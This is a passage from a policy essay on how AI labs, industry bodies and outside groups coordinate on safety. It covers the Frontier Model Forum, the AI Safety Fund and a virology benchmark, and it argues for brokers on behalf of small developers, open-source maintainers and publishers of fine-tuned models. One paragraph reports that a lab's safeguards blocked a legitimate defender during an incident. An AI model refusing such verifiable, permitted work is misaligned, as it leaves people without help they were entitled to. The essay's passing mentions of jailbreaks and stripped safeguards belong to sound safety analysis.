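The argument is strongest for talks between the largest labs. Mowshowitz, in *AI #188*, reads the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 as permission for the labs to meet and agree on safety standards. The accord would not protect the labs from a private antitrust suit, but it makes an independent host for those meetings less necessary. In December, eight companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI jointly urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, as did the US government. Large companies can evidently agree quickly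 when they face the same technical threat.

### How a standing body can help outsiders

A researcher who sees a mistake in the FMF's jailbreak scale can send the FMF a comment by 21 December 2026, and the FMF will consider it with its members. In 2022, an outsider had to find the right person at each lab and persuade every company separately.

A common body also reduces the number of agreements that companies need. If six companies each signed a separate contract with every other, they would need 15 in total, and a seventh company would have to sign six more. Through the FMF, the seventh company can join an existing agreement. New projects can also reuse much of the legal work by building on rules that lawyers helped to write. Lawyers accounted for about a fifth of the FMF's spending in its first year.

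Standing bodies can also keep a project going when another organisation closes. The Meridian Institute, which originally ran the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The FMF took over the fund and made the second round of grants five months later. If no body had been able to take over, the outside researchers might have lost their funding.

Agreement can still be slow. The members signed the information-sharing agreement about 17 months after the FMF hired its director, and as of May 2026 sharing with other companies was only a plan. Consensus may also produce weak documents, because any of the six companies could hold up a text it dislikes. An outsider who wants a stricter standard may do better to persuade one company to adopt it publicly first, then ask the FMF to recommend it to the others.

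### What happened in practice

The Virology Capabilities Test is an example of outsiders and an industry body achieving more together. SecureBio, an independent non-profit, built it with money from the AI Safety Fund, which came from the labs and philanthropic donors. Its 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images, cover practical problems in virus research. They test whether a model can help someone whose experiment has gone wrong, which is closer to the real danger than textbook knowledge. Company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can all use the test.

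*Deep Ignorance*, a data-filtering study by AISI and EleutherAI, is an example of outsiders doing work that company staff had not published. The labs had the skill and computing power to run a similar study but less reason to publish the results, so more staff would not necessarily have helped.

Concordia AI wrote a release framework with Z.ai, a developer that the Frontier Model Forum has not admitted. OpenAI or Anthropic would have found it difficult to work with Z.ai on this during the distillation dispute. The framework's effect on Z.ai's releases is still uncertain, but no industry body appears to have come closer to influencing them.

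The attack on Hugging Face shows that having staff in the right positions is not enough. When the alarm went off on 27 June 2026, OpenAI had monitoring tools, on-call staff and a seat on the FMF's board, and the information-sharing agreement had been in place for 15 months. Staff still let the test continue. An independent broker could not have done better, because nobody outside OpenAI could see the alarm. An evaluator working inside the company might have seen it, but could have warned Hugging Face only with permission.

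By contrast, an outsider could have helped prevent Hugging Face's trouble with closed models. Anthropic's safeguards blocked a legitimate defender whose identity was easy to check. Asking the labs beforehand how a host could get emergency access might have exposed the gap, and anyone could have asked without secret information. A broker could run a yearly practice emergency with a few hosts and labs and publish which requests the safeguards blocked.

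Together, these cases support the crowding argument only for coordination among the large labs. Outsiders made the most difference where companies had no reason to publish their work or could not easily approach the other side.

### Finding a neutral broker

A broker between labs and open developers needs money that doesn't come from only one side. The FMF is funded by fees from its members, and its directors represent those companies. IBM and Meta are founding co-chairs of both of the AI Alliance's non-profits. Either organization could support a joint project, but the other side would have reason to doubt that organization's neutrality.

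A government institute avoids that problem and has technical skill, but it depends on politics. In October 2026, Mowshowitz reported that the White House was "actively cutting off UK AISI". If that continues, the institute could find it harder to handle confidential material from American labs. A private organisation with several funders may be more dependable. The AI Safety Fund's mix of company and charitable money is a useful model if an independent board chooses the projects.

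### People who still have no seat

#### Small model developers

Small developers can join the AI Alliance, but membership doesn't give them access to the FMF's private warnings. Twenty of them could split the FMF's membership fee, estimated at $500,000, for $25,000 each. But the FMF would have to change its rules to admit them, since none of them trains frontier models. It could offer the group an observer's seat, with access to warnings about dangerous capabilities but not to working jailbreaks.

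Testing would be easier to arrange. A small developer may be able to obtain the Virology Capabilities Test but have nobody who understands the results. A donor could pay SecureBio or a similar group to test small developers' models before release and report to each developer privately. The testers could then publish anonymous totals so that other small companies learn how often such models pose a problem.

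#### Volunteer maintainers

Large open-source projects often have a foundation that represents them. The Rust Foundation, for example, is a founding member of Akrites. A volunteer who maintains one small library has no such representative, even though Akrites may one day have to decide whether that volunteer is still active. Maintainers have raised this on a public mailing list and received replies, but posting there doesn't give them a vote on the rules.

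A broker could help maintainers elect representatives and negotiate a fair waiting period before Akrites takes over a project. Somebody would also have to pay the representatives, because volunteers give up an evening or a day's income to attend meetings that the companies' engineers attend as part of their jobs. At a full-time rate of $100,000 a year, $500,000 would pay 25 maintainers for one day a week for a year, and they could also spend part of that day reviewing fixes.

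The appeal for new encryption makes this more urgent. The companies that signed it can change their own products, but much of the internet depends on open-source encryption libraries such as OpenSSL. OpenSSL's team was dealing with a surge in security reports before anyone asked for a faster transition.

#### People who publish modified models

Hugging Face hosts more than 151,000 models derived from Qwen alone. None of the bodies in the table was set up to represent the people who publish these models, and many of those people probably don't think of themselves as AI developers. Some remove safeguards on purpose and would ignore a safety programme. Others adapt a model for medicine or customer service and may weaken its safety training without noticing.

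The honest publishers need a short test to run after fine-tuning, and a way to hear about flaws in the original model. A toolmaker could build the test from existing software. Hugging Face could ask publishers for a contact address and send them warnings automatically.

One person can help only a small share of the publishers individually. At ten minutes each, contacting the publishers of 151,000 models would take about 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Contacting 300 would take 50 hours. A researcher could start by measuring how downloads are spread across the modified versions. If a few hundred account for most downloads, one person could contact their publishers in under two weeks to find out which safety tests they run, and then help those who run none.
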